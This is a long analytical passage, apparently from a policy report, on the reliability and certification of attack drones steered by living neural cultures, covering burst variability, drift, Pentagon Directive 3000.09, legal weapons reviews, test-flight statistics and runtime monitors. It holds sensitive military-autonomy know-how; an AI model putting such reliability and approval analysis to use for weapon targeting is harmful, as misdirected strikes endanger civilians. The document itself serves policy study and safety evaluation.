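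Unfamiliar scenes cause a different kind of error. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions. One reason lies in how many image-recognition networks report their answers. The network gives each category a raw score, and a calculation called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

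*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

Here *sᵢ* is the raw score for category *i* and *pᵢ* is its share. Suppose a network has only the categories "tank", "truck" and "bus", and is given an image of a combine harvester. If the raw scores are 4, 1 and 0, the network reports "tank" at 94 percent. This means that the harvester looks more like a tank than like a truck or a bus, not that it has a 94 percent chance of being a tank. Designers can add an "unknown" category or reject low percentages, but a rule that rejected everything below 90 percent would still accept the label "tank" here.

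Software parts that work properly alone can fail when they work together. Suppose a navigation program tells an engine controller to hold 20 knots until it receives another command. If a later "stop" message gets lost, the controller will keep holding 20 knots, as instructed. Engineers testing each program separately would find nothing wrong. The fault might also appear only when two messages arrive within a few thousandths of a second of each other, so a hundred good runs would not rule it out. The public account of the Navy's accidents describes a breakdown between two sets of software, though not this particular one.

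The number of pairs that can interact grows much faster than the number of drones. Two drones form one pair, but ten form 45 and a hundred form 4,950. If two drones approach head-on, each programmed to swerve towards whichever side has more room, both may choose the same side, detect each other and swerve back together, like two people in a corridor. This can happen even when each drone follows its rule exactly. Spazian and colleagues warn that such hidden interactions can create feedback loops, and that backup systems meant to reduce the risk can make the whole system more complex. Some of the drones may also belong to the enemy, and nobody can test their software in advance.

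After an accident, engineers can often find the step that went wrong by running the recorded sensor data through an exact copy of the program. But a loitering munition usually destroys any recording it carries when it hits its target.

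## What would living neurons add to the unpredictability?

After an accident with a conventional drone, engineers can load the same program again, but they can't return a neural culture to the state it was in, because its synapses keep changing for as long as it lives. Jammed signals and unfamiliar scenes would still disrupt a drone steered by a culture, as they do electronic drones. The drone would also depend on a component that can respond differently to the same input from one second, or one day, to the next. How much this matters depends on whether the variation changes the drone's path.

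Many of the best measurements, some of them 20 years old, come from rat neurons in still, warm incubators. Human neurons grown on newer chips may be more or less predictable.

### Bursts, and the same pulse twice

Much of a neural culture's spontaneous firing comes in bursts, in which most of the neurons fire together, usually for less than a second. In *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns*, Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006) followed 58 cultures of rat cortex for five weeks and found that firing could rise a hundredfold during a burst. Bursts came 1 to 300 seconds apart. Some cultures fired 4 to 12 bursts in quick succession and then none for several minutes.

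A burst during the count could overwhelm a spike-counting decoder like the one Zhou and colleagues used, because it adds spikes to all three output regions. The region with the highest count may then have little to do with the smell. *State-Dependent Propagation of Neuronal Sub-Population in Spontaneous Synchronized Bursts* reports an average of 139 bursts in ten minutes across five cultures about three weeks old. If bursts came at that rate and at random times, 37 percent of two-second counts would include at least one.

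A designer could reduce the bursts. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, suppressed them completely by spreading steady background stimulation over 20 to 40 electrodes. The suppression lasted only as long as the stimulation did, so a drone that relied on it would have one more thing that could fail.

Identical pulses also produce different responses. In a typical experiment in the same paper, a pulse produced roughly 10 to 100 spikes across the whole array if it didn't trigger a burst, and could produce more than 500 if it did. No electrode triggered bursts reliably. If 4 out of 20 pulses triggered a burst in one hour, 3 or 5 might easily do so in the next.

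Some of this variation comes from the timing of the culture's own bursts of activity. In *State-dependent representation of stimulus-evoked activity in high-density recordings of neural cultures*, Nieus, D'Andrea and colleagues (2018) stimulated five cultures at eight sites, 60 times each, while recording from 4,096 electrodes. A pulse that arrived within about half a second of a burst produced a weaker response. They also calculated how much the culture's total firing revealed about which site they had stimulated. Identifying one of eight equally likely sites takes 3 bits, or three yes-or-no answers. In the first tenth of a second, the firing supplied 0.29 bits on average, and 0.44 bits when the calculation included the time since the last burst.

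A decoder that tracked bursts could therefore extract about 50% more information from the same tissue, but 0.44 bits is still far less than 3. Total firing is a crude measure, though, and a decoder that identified which neurons had fired could do better.

### Change over minutes, hours and days

A short test can miss slower changes. *Interaction of electrically evoked activity with intrinsic dynamics of cultured cortical networks* describes cultures that went quiet about every four minutes. A drone that searched for 15 minutes would go through three or four of these lulls, but a two-minute test before take-off might not include any.

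Drift over hours can be as large as the changes that experimenters try to produce. In *Searching for plasticity*, Wagenaar and colleagues recorded cultures for two hours, gave them several minutes of strong stimulation and recorded them for two hours more. They compared the change in burst rate from the hour before the stimulation to the hour after it with the change between the two hours before it, when they had done nothing to alter the culture. Only one experiment in 28 showed a significantly larger change across the stimulation, and they suspected it was a fluke.

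They also warn that drift in such recordings typically "substantially exceeds" the variation between repeated trials. This could mislead anyone testing a drone, because a hundred trials in one hour might agree closely and the next hour's results might still fall outside their range.

Other researchers have had more success changing cultures deliberately. In *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010) repeated a well-known procedure that other laboratories had found hard to reproduce. The procedure stimulates a culture until the desired response appears. It always changed the network's connections much more than random stimulation or no stimulation did, and on average it improved the response, but in some experiments it did not seem to work. So drift does not always obscure learning, but an army would need the procedure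 to work on the particular culture in its drone.

### Differences between cultures

Wagenaar and colleagues tried to grow their 58 cultures under constant conditions. One person prepared and handled all of them, and one technician did all the dissections. To compare two recordings, they used the index

*D* = |*f*₁ − *f*₂| / (*f*₁ + *f*₂)

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the average firing rates. The index is 0 if the rates are equal and close to 1 if one is much larger. On this measure, a culture differed from its sisters in the same batch only slightly more than it differed from itself a day later. Cultures from different batches differed substantially more. In other experiments, *A "Spike-Based" Grammar Underlies Directional Modification in Network Connectivity* found that spontaneous firing typically ranged from 10 to 70 spikes per second from one network to another.

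Frozen human stem cells might give more uniform batches than rat embryos, but Zhou and colleagues still thought it necessary to run each combination of settings on several cultures and combine the scores. This is a good way to choose settings, and good settings carry over to fresh cultures, so designers would not have to start again with each one. But a drone might carry the worst culture in the group, and a combined score gives little information about how that culture performs.

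### Forgetting, ageing and rough handling

Cultures do not keep their skills reliably. DARPA writes that published demonstrations "do not retain performance over time", and the organoids that learned to balance a pole had lost the skill after 45 minutes of rest. *Learning populations with hubs govern the initiation and propagation of spontaneous bursts* reports a better result, with cultures whose responses stayed within a stable range for four hours after training. However, the researchers tested the cultures every half hour with the training stimulus, which may have refreshed the learning. Four hours is also well short of the 24 that DARPA wants in its first phase.

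Nobody has established that cultures forget their training on a predictable schedule, or that two cultures trained together would forget at the same rate. If forgetting did follow a schedule, an army could easily plan for it by retraining each culture an hour before launch.

Cultures also change with age. In the 58 rat cultures, the share of pulses that triggered a burst fell after about four weeks, although the immediate response to each pulse held steady. Recording stopped at about five weeks, an age at which the human cultures in the grid experiment were still maturing. Human neurons develop more slowly than rat neurons, so the ages do not correspond exactly, but the rat data cannot show how a processor would behave in its fifth month.

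Handling can also disturb the tissue. When Wagenaar and colleagues moved young cultures into the recording device, many fired a series of bursts that lasted a minute or two. Lifting the device and putting it down again set off another. The effect mostly faded within five minutes. It appeared mainly in cultures less than 20 days old, which are younger than any likely processor, but a take-off is also much rougher than a careful lift.

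The fluid around the neurons matters as well as the movement. *Searching for plasticity* reports single-culture checks in which adding a little magnesium stopped the spontaneous bursts and adding a little potassium made the neurons fire more. A pump that delivered slightly the wrong mixture could therefore change a drone's steering without triggering any electronic fault.

### What a chip permits and tissue does not

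Chips also age, overheat and fail. But engineers can do four things with a trained artificial network that they cannot do with a culture.

| Operation | Trained network on a chip | Neural culture |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Load the same numbers onto every drone | Grow another culture and teach it the task again |
| Freeze | Switch learning off before launch | The synapses keep changing while the cells live |
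| Rerun | Feed in recorded data and get the same decision | Deliver the same pulses to tissue that has since changed |
| Restore | Reload last month's version | Last month's state no longer exists |

Suppose a drone turns right when it should have turned left. With a frozen network and a recording of the sensor data, an engineer can reproduce the wrong turn. She can strengthen the smell on the left by 10 percent and see whether the network then chooses left. After changing the software, she can rerun every old test to check that nothing else has broken. With a culture, she can repeat the pulses almost perfectly, but each repetition stimulates the tissue again and may change it. She could still estimate how often the culture makes this kind of mistake, but she could not find out what it would have done at that moment if the smell had been stronger.

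Literally freezing the cells does not help, since Zhou and colleagues freeze theirs before a network has formed. A drug could help hold the synapses still, for example by blocking NMDA receptors, which would interfere with one of the main mechanisms of lasting change. But the drug would also alter the behaviour that the engineer wanted to preserve. When Wagenaar and colleagues blocked these receptors in a culture, its bursts stopped for a time. Other kinds of change would continue despite the drug.

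These limits are partly technological. Patel and colleagues write that modern technology does not "yet" allow the cellular mechanisms and synaptic interactions of a living network to be replicated. A future scanner might record every synapse in a culture, but to restore the culture, engineers would also have to rebuild those synapses in living tissue, which is much harder.

### Monday's decoder on Thursday

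Drift could affect how a drone steers. Suppose a decoder counts the spikes in a left and a right region and subtracts the right count from the left. The drone turns left if the result is above zero and right otherwise. On Monday, the result averages +10 when a smell is on the left and −10 when it is on the right. Individual results follow a bell curve around these averages with a standard deviation of 8, so the drone turns the correct way 89 percent of the time.

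By Thursday, the neurons near the left electrodes have become less active, and the left count is 12 lower whatever the smell. The averages are now −2 and −22.

| | Smell on left | Smell on right | Cut-off | Correct turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +10 | −10 | 0 | 89% |
| Thursday, old cut-off | −2 | −22 | 0 | 70% |
| Thursday, new cut-off | −2 | −22 | −12 | 89% |

The 70 percent figure hides a serious bias. The drone almost always turns correctly when the smell is on the right, but turns the wrong way 60 percent of the time when it is on the left. The software has not changed, so inspecting the decoder would not reveal a fault.

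The culture still distinguishes the two smells as well as it did on Monday, so recalibration works. An engineer presents each smell several times, finds the new averages and moves the cut-off halfway between them, to −12. If the left region's idle firing has also dropped by 12, she can correct the count without presenting any smells. Zhou and colleagues automated this kind of correction by measuring each region's spontaneous activity just before every episode.

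Checking idle activity will not catch every kind of drift. *Random Neuronal Networks show homeostatic regulation of global activity* describes cultures in which training left average activity unchanged but lastingly strengthened some pathways and weakened others. If a culture had the same idle activity on Thursday as on Monday but now responded to a smell on the left as it used to respond to one on the right, the automatic correction would miss the change, and only a test with known smells would reveal it.

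Calibration itself can also go wrong. Suppose the engineer takes ten counts from one region, nine of them 30 spikes and the tenth 500 because of a burst. The average is 77, and a cut-off based on it would be badly wrong. Using the middle value, 30, would solve this. A harder problem to avoid is that frequent calibration might disturb the tissue and change the responses the engineer is trying to measure. Wagenaar and colleagues stimulated one electrode once a second for an hour and found that the culture's responses weakened significantly, then recovered when the pulses became rarer.

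After recalibration, the drone has a cut-off that Monday's tests didn't use, and its tissue has changed since then. The 89 percent figure has to be measured again, and the new figure will be valid only until the culture drifts further. A decoder could keep adjusting itself in flight, but it would have no known smells to learn from there. If it used its own outputs as the correct answers, errors could build up, as they do when a camera tracker gradually starts to follow a tree.

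### Why animals manage

Animals steer with neurons that drift and fire irregularly, yet they are reliable enough that people trust guide dogs in traffic. In *Spontaneous Infraslow Fluctuations Modulate Hippocampal EPSP-PS Coupling*, researchers gave rats 420 pulses of constant strength in 28 minutes. One measure of the response, the size of the combined spike from many neurons, had a standard deviation of 38 percent of its average, but rats still find their way home. According to *Where's the Noise?*, the brain's earlier spontaneous activity seems to explain much of the variation in the cortex's responses to identical stimuli. Bursts of activity have a similar effect on neurons grown in a dish. Since animals are reliable despite this variation, variable responses alone do not disqualify living neurons.

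The brain also keeps some things steady. *Long-term stability of cortical ensembles* found that groups of neurons in the visual cortex stayed stable for weeks, and Skinner's pigeons still struck the right target after six years without practice. But these results come from whole brains, which have specialised regions that developed together and a body that senses the effect of each movement. A culture has the same kind of cells without most of that organisation, so the pigeons' memory is not evidence of how well an organoid would remember. Developers may one day reproduce enough of that organisation, and DARPA is paying teams to try.

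Part of the animal's advantage comes from correcting mistakes, which a drone can also do. Suppose a drone moves one metre towards the source in 70 percent of its steps and one metre away in the rest. It gains 0.4 metres per step on average and covers 50 metres in about 125 steps. Its destination would be fairly predictable even though its path was erratic. Cultures showed a weak version of this in the grid experiment, where the best ones collected far more reward than the baselines despite many wrong moves. Correction works against random errors but not against drift that pushes the success rate below half. At 45 percent, the same drone would be about 10 metres further from the source after 100 steps.

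Averaging over many neurons is another reply, and the mathematics shows where it fails. If each of *N* neurons has a standard deviation of *σ*, and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of their average is

*σ* √[1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*ρ*]

If *σ* is 40 percent of the average response and the neurons are uncorrelated, averaging over 100 neurons reduces the variation to 4 percent. With a correlation of only 0.1, the variation falls only to 13 percent, and averaging over 10,000 neurons hardly lowers it further. Bursts make neurons vary together, so averaging removes much less noise from a culture than its large number of cells suggests. Nieus and colleagues also found that a small number of neurons carried most of the information about the stimulus, so averaging over all of them could obscure the useful signal.

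A drone could instead carry several cultures and have them vote, but shared mistakes would be a problem, as with Skinner's pigeons. Cultures from the same batch develop very similarly, according to *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns*. Cultures from different batches would probably work better together, but they would also disagree more often.

Makers could also reject bad cultures before they reached a drone. *Early prediction of developing spontaneous activity in cultured neuronal networks* found that activity at 6 to 8 days predicted activity at 13 to 18 days. *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity* describes a procedure that screens cultures before an experiment and discards those whose activity varies too much. The evidence for this reply comes from real cultures, but it concerns firing rates and responses to pulses. A culture that fires steadily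 might still steer badly or lose its training overnight.

Limiting the commands the decoder can send to the drone is the safeguard that depends least on the biology. The cultures in the grid experiment had only three commands, and DARPA's drone would need only directions. However strangely the cells fired, they could not release a bomb through a decoder that had no command for it, and a designer can verify this by reading the software. But the safeguard limits each action much more than it limits the result, because three commands can form about 3.5 billion different sequences in 20 steps. If the drone explodes wherever it arrives, the sequence of turns matters most.

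Large artificial networks are also opaque, which weakens any claim that living tissue is uniquely hard to understand. A chip that kept learning in service would also drift from the version that passed its tests, but its operators could save a copy every hour and restore an earlier one. The fairest comparison is therefore between a neuron culture and a learning chip with good backups.

### Which kind of unpredictability gets worse

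None of these mechanisms involves a motive. A small shift in a spike count is enough to explain a wrong turn, and nothing in the published experiments suggests that a culture could form hostile intentions. A culture that received only smell readings and feedback would have no information about who launched the drone or what it was for.

Living neurons would most clearly worsen technical unpredictability, the risk that a weapon performs less reliably than it did in tests. Drift, forgetting and ageing can make a test result out of date, even if the drone flies in the same conditions as the test. The size of the effect is unknown because no one has published measurements of a culture's drift on a moving drone. It might be small if the mission is short, the calibration is recent and the decoder allows few commands. The risk would be much greater if the culture had been in storage for a month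 since its last test.

Operational unpredictability would increase less, since it comes mainly from the surroundings and from how far the drone can roam. Still, the culture's recent activity would also affect how the drone behaved. Two drones with sister cultures could take off together in the same wind and respond differently because one culture had just fired a burst. If the cultures also kept learning in flight, what they encountered early in a mission could change how they responded later.

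Before a mission, a commander may find a large artificial network just as hard to explain as a culture of living neurons. But an accident would be harder to investigate if the drone used a culture. Investigators can rerun an artificial network, changing one input at a time, whereas a culture that survived the crash would no longer be in the state that caused the crash.

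## Could such a drone be tested well enough to be approved?

A day of test flights without a failure would show only that a drone steered by a neural culture failed less than about 1 percent of the time that day. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take more than three months of such flights, and the result would apply only to the culture that made them. Engineers can add simple electronics that keep the drone inside a set area, and they can test those electronics far more thoroughly than the culture. But they can't use them to check whether the drone is approaching a lawful target. Testing could probably justify approving an unarmed search drone, but not one that attacked whatever it found by smell.

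### What the Pentagon requires

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover DARPA's drone. It also doesn't apply to mines, so it might not cover a living sensor that set off a buried explosive.

An armed drone that selected its own targets would normally go through senior review twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it after reviewing the design and test plans. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman review the test results, training and controls. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the 2023 revision of the policy turned a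 vague review process into a clear procedure without adding major new limits on development.

The directive requires testers to try the weapon in realistic battle conditions, against opponents who adapt, and to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Failures must be rare enough to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the evidence must be stronger where a mistake would do more harm. The directive sets no numerical pass mark, so officials decide how to apply these standards to each weapon.

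The senior review may not apply, depending on whether the operator or the drone selects the target. If an operator sends a drone to attack any source of ammonia within a square kilometre, she has chosen only a general class of target, so the drone is an autonomous weapon and needs both reviews. Suppose instead that she has one workshop in mind, launches the drone 50 metres away, and expects no other source of ammonia nearby. The Department of Defense counts a homing munition as semi-autonomous if its users' procedures make it likely that its sensor will find only the target they selected. The same drone, with the same culture, could then avoid the senior review because of what the operator knew about the area, although it would still need testing and a legal review.

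Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar gap. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks. A drone that follows a smell could face the same problem if the wind changed and brought vapour from elsewhere.

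The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing, so formally even an urgently needed drone must go through realistic tests. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent, and pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA.

### A weapon that changes by itself

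Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any change requires new tests to confirm that its safety features still work. Testers look for new "operating states", or new values of the variables that describe the system's status, and may have to test each one. This suits software, where someone writes a new version and then tests it, but the synapses in a neural culture change without anyone deciding to modify the weapon. Retesting would never end if officials treated every shift in the tissue as a new operating state, but if they treated the tissue as a fixed part, the drone could drift far from its tested behaviour without triggering a retest.

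The rules on monitoring have the same weakness. They call for extra tests after changes to "the system design or operational environment", and drift is neither kind of change. A careful reviewer could still insist on retesting because the weapon must work as anticipated, but the rules seem to have been written for a machine that doesn't change on its own.

Before a weapon enters service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They could load a new decoder in minutes, which would sometimes be enough, as when a new cut-off restores a drifting drone's steering. But if the culture no longer responded differently to two smells, no decoder could distinguish them, and a replacement culture would take at least two months to mature.

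### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the order could lead to a major change in autonomous weapons policy. No new version had appeared in news coverage by early October, although the department may have issued one without publicity. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

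Pentagon policy appears to be moving toward greater autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April. In the new text, the Pentagon envisages AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and suggests that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

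On 28 September, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed a memo to speed up the approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* says the armed services may not repeat a weapon's safety review if its "system, configuration and use case" have stayed the same, unless a significant change has introduced a new danger. The memo doesn't cover attack drones that follow a smell. If a similar rule applied to them, officials would have to decide whether a freshly grown culture was the same configuration as the previous one.

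### The weapons review

Lawyers carry out a separate check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews, including when the military modifies a weapon.

Part of a weapons review is deciding whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a specific military target. The answer depends partly on test data. For a smell-guided drone, lawyers would need to know how often it reached the wrong source, and in what surroundings. Even if the drone passed the review, the commander would still have to judge whether each attack was lawful.

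Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon that keeps learning after its review must be reviewed again. On the strict view, any learning that affects how a weapon chooses or attacks targets modifies it, so the army must review it again before using it. That would keep a drone with a neural culture permanently grounded. On the looser view, a review can approve a range of behaviour in advance, and the army needs a new one only if the weapon leaves that range. This works only if somebody can define the range and notice when the weapon has left it. Directive 3000.09 is closer to the looser view, since a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected opposition "substantially differ" from those already approved.

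The US Food and Drug Administration applies a version of the looser view to medical software that uses AI. A manufacturer can describe the changes it plans to make and how it will test each one, and the agency authorises the plan together with the product. The method depends on the manufacturer being able to test each new version before it is used and withhold a bad one. A manufacturer can't do this with a culture, because the tissue changes while it is steering the drone.

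Researchers have also written programs that can prove facts about a trained artificial network, for example that no small change in the brightness of an image will make the network output a left turn. The proof uses the network's exact connection weights, so engineers have to run it again if the network learns anything further. They don't have these weights for a culture of living neurons, so they would have to rely mainly on trials.

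### How many flights are enough?

Suppose a test flight fails if the drone goes to the wrong source, and the chance of this is *p* on every flight. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, testers calculate the value of *p* at which a faultless run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

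The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the testers would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

The second phase of DARPA's programme allows five minutes for each search. A drone that flew these searches without pause could make 288 flights a day.

| Flights without a failure | Time needed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
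|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2.4 hours | 10% |
| 288 | 1 day | 1% |
| 864 | 3 days | 0.35% |
| 3,000 | 10 days | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 104 days | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If a culture drifts from day to day, Monday's flights provide little information about Thursday's failure rate, so testers can never combine enough days of flights to reach the last row. If DARPA's teams meet their target of having a culture keep a skill for 72 hours, testers might fairly combine three days of flights. Even that is generous, because a culture could keep its average score while a rare and dangerous mistake became more common.

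Real tests would also take longer. The organoids that balanced a pole rested for 45 minutes of every hour. On that schedule a drone could make only 72 flights a day, so 30,000 flights would take 417 days, more than twice as long as a CL1 can keep neurons alive. A single failure would raise the number of flights needed to about 47,000.

Engineers could load a thousand copies of a frozen artificial network into a thousand simulators and finish 30,000 five-minute searches in two and a half hours. The results would be only as good as the simulator, but the engineers could use their real flights to check its accuracy.

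A rate of 1 in 10,000 may be reasonable even though ordinary munitions often fail to explode, because attacking the wrong building is a different kind of failure. An army that launched 10,000 drones would expect about one wrong attack at that rate, and about 100 at a rate of 1 percent.

### When the formula misleads

The calculation assumes that the flights are independent, that each is equally likely to fail, that test conditions match real ones, and that the testers recognise every failure. A neural culture puts the first two assumptions in doubt. Suppose the tissue's condition changes once an hour and determines whether every flight in that hour succeeds. The twelve flights in an hour then provide no more information than one, so a day's 288 flights count as only 24. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 12 percent. Testers could make the flights more independent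 by spacing them out, but they would then complete fewer flights.

Test conditions matter just as much. Suppose one real mission in 50 has a livestock shed near the target, and the testers copy that proportion. Only 600 of their 30,000 flights will involve a shed, so the bound for those flights is 0.5 percent, 50 times weaker than the overall figure. It would be better to fly many more of the dangerous cases and report them separately. Otherwise the test would have the same weakness as a Patriot test with hardly any friendly aircraft.

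DARPA tells teams to plan for demonstrations of up to five days. One drone flying around the clock could make at most 1,440 searches in that time. If it made no errors and the culture stayed the same throughout, those searches would put an upper bound of about 0.2 percent on its failure rate. That is far too little testing to approve a weapon, though it is plenty for deciding whether an idea deserves more money.

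### Testing one culture or all of them

An army would buy many drones, and each would carry a different culture. Suppose testers examine ten randomly chosen cultures and find no faults. By the same formula, without the approximation, up to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent, of all cultures made this way could still be faulty. Testers would need 59 good cultures in a row to bring that figure below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent. At $35,000 for each CL1, the machines needed to test 299 cultures side by side would cost more than $10 million.

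Even these figures assume that the testers can recognise a faulty culture, but a culture that fails on 1 percent of flights has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 without a failure. The sample must also resemble the cultures the army will later use. Testing ten cultures from a single batch is closer to one independent test than to ten, and a change of donor or growth recipe would weaken the evidence further.

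If 100 cultures each made 300 flights, the testers would have 30,000 flights in about a day. A faultless result would put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 if all cultures had the same rate. But if the failures were concentrated in a few very bad cultures, up to 3 percent of all cultures could be bad and the testers might still have picked 100 good ones, so the average failure rate could be as high as 3 percent. The real figure would depend on how much cultures vary, which the testers would have to measure first.

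### A guard around the culture

The best engineering reply is to add a runtime monitor instead of trying to prove that the culture is reliable. A runtime monitor is a simple, separately tested component that overrides a complex controller when the controller leaves set limits. The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind to guard against pilot error. It predicts the aircraft's path over a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, whether unconscious or distracted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

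On a smell-guided drone, the culture and its decoder would produce a direction, and the monitor would check it before the motors responded. The designers would choose the rules in advance, and the commander would set the area and the time limit before launch. In flight, the monitor would work without human input, because a person might be too slow or out of contact. It would use its own position and height sensors, not the culture's activity. If a move could leave the drone unable to stop inside the boundary, a conventional autopilot would take over.

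The calculation is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It travels 5 metres before it starts braking and 12.5 metres while it brakes. If its estimated position could be wrong by 5 metres, the autopilot must take over at least 22.5 metres from the boundary. The monitor can enforce a maximum altitude, a minimum distance from a hospital or a time limit in much the same way.

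A software monitor that catches the culture when it heads out of bounds removes much of the testing needed. Suppose tests show that the culture heads out of bounds on fewer than 1 percent of flights, and that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases. If the monitor's chance of failing does not depend on what the culture is doing, the drone will leave its area on fewer than 1 flight in 100,000. Showing the two rates separately takes about 300 and 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with 300,000 for the whole drone. If each rate is shown with 95 percent confidence, both hold with at least 90 percent confidence. Because the monitor is ordinary software, engineers can also copy it, freeze it and rerun its tests.

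The monitor depends on its sensors. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the position error may grow from a few metres to hundreds within minutes, and the monitor must widen its margin or end the flight. The monitor also needs a safe fallback. A quadcopter can hover or land, but a winged munition can't stop in the air, so it might have to circle and then dive into an empty area the commander chose beforehand. Any fallback should disarm the warhead first, or the drone may leave a live bomb where people could find it.

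Such a monitor would help meet one requirement of Directive 3000.09. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. The requirement does not cover how the weapon steers, so a monitor could satisfy it even if the culture were erratic.

### Inside the boundary

The monitor works because a drone can measure height, position and time and compare them with a limit. Whether a target is lawful depends on what the place is for, who is there, how much military advantage the attack would bring and how many civilians it might kill, and no sensor measures these directly.

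Suppose a bomb workshop and a livestock shed inside the permitted area both give off ammonia. The culture steers the drone towards the shed. Every turn keeps the drone below its maximum altitude and inside its boundary, so the monitor does not intervene, and the drone destroys the shed.

A designer could give the monitor a camera and software that tells workshops from sheds. But this software would no longer be simple, and it would have to pass the same sort of demanding test that the monitor was meant to avoid. The monitor would not protect against an attack on the shed if the software failed that test. If it passed, the software could select the target itself, and the culture would only be steering.

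Boundaries can still prevent some unlawful attacks. A commander who knows about the shed can draw the permitted area around it, and can exclude mapped schools and hospitals. If she draws the area so tightly that it contains only one building, she has in effect chosen the target herself. But boundaries based on a map can't account for recent changes, such as a family taking shelter in the workshop an hour ago.

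The remaining option is to have a person approve the attack. The drone could stop at the source, send back a picture and wait for permission. This is probably the strongest safeguard, if the operator has enough time and information to refuse. It also requires a radio link at the end of the flight, when the link is most likely to fail. Without one, the drone would have to abandon the attack.

### Votes, checks and short lives

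Several cultures could vote, as Skinner's pigeons did. Suppose each of three cultures fails on 1 percent of flights. If their failures are unrelated, at least two fail together on about 0.03 percent of flights. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three, such as warm fluid or a strange smell, that rate rises to about 0.12 percent, which is four times as high but still well below the rate for a single culture. Testers would have to fly the three together to learn how often their failures coincide, and replacing one would create an untested trio.

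Testing each culture just before its flight would deal with drift more directly. Ten trial searches would take 50 minutes. A culture that fails 30 percent of the time would fail at least one of them in 97 cases out of 100, but a culture that fails 5 percent of the time would do so in only 40. Ten searches would therefore be enough to reject most bad cultures, but too few to show that a culture is good. Presenting smells on a bench would be faster. At 12 seconds for each response, a technician could make 288 checks in under an hour, although a correct response on the bench is less informative than a successful search. The checks might also change the tissue, so more of them wouldn't always be better.

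An army could limit drift by discarding each culture after a short period. If each culture served for one week, the army would have to replace 1,000 a week to keep 1,000 ready. Since each takes 60 days to mature on its chip, about 8,600 more would have to be growing at any time. That might make sense for a small specialist unit, but hardly for a weapon needed in large numbers.

Giving the culture a smaller role would be cheaper, but DARPA favours proposals that do as much as possible with living tissue and as little as possible with conventional computing. A weapon would be safer if the culture only suggested where to search, while tested electronics or a person controlled everything that could do harm.

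### How examiners certify a dog

Police forces and armies already rely on sniffer dogs, living detectors that nobody can copy, freeze or reset. A dog keeps learning after its test, and two dogs from the same litter may differ. Examiners therefore certify each dog individually, usually together with its handler, and repeat the test regularly, often once a year. In a typical test, they hide samples in some rooms or vehicles and leave others empty, and the dog has to find the samples without giving false alerts. In a well-run test, the handler doesn't know where the samples are, because dogs respond to small unintended cues from people.

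Examiners could certify a neural culture together with its decoder, much as they certify a dog with its handler. Changing either the culture or the decoder would cancel the certificate. Whoever adjusts the decoder should not know which smell is coming next.

A dog that finds all 20 hidden samples in a certification test has shown only that it misses fewer than about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. People accept this limited evidence partly because dogs keep their skills for a long time and handlers continue training them between tests. A certificate for a culture would have to expire much sooner. Even a one-day certificate would have been far too long for the organoids that lost the ability to balance a pole after 45 minutes.

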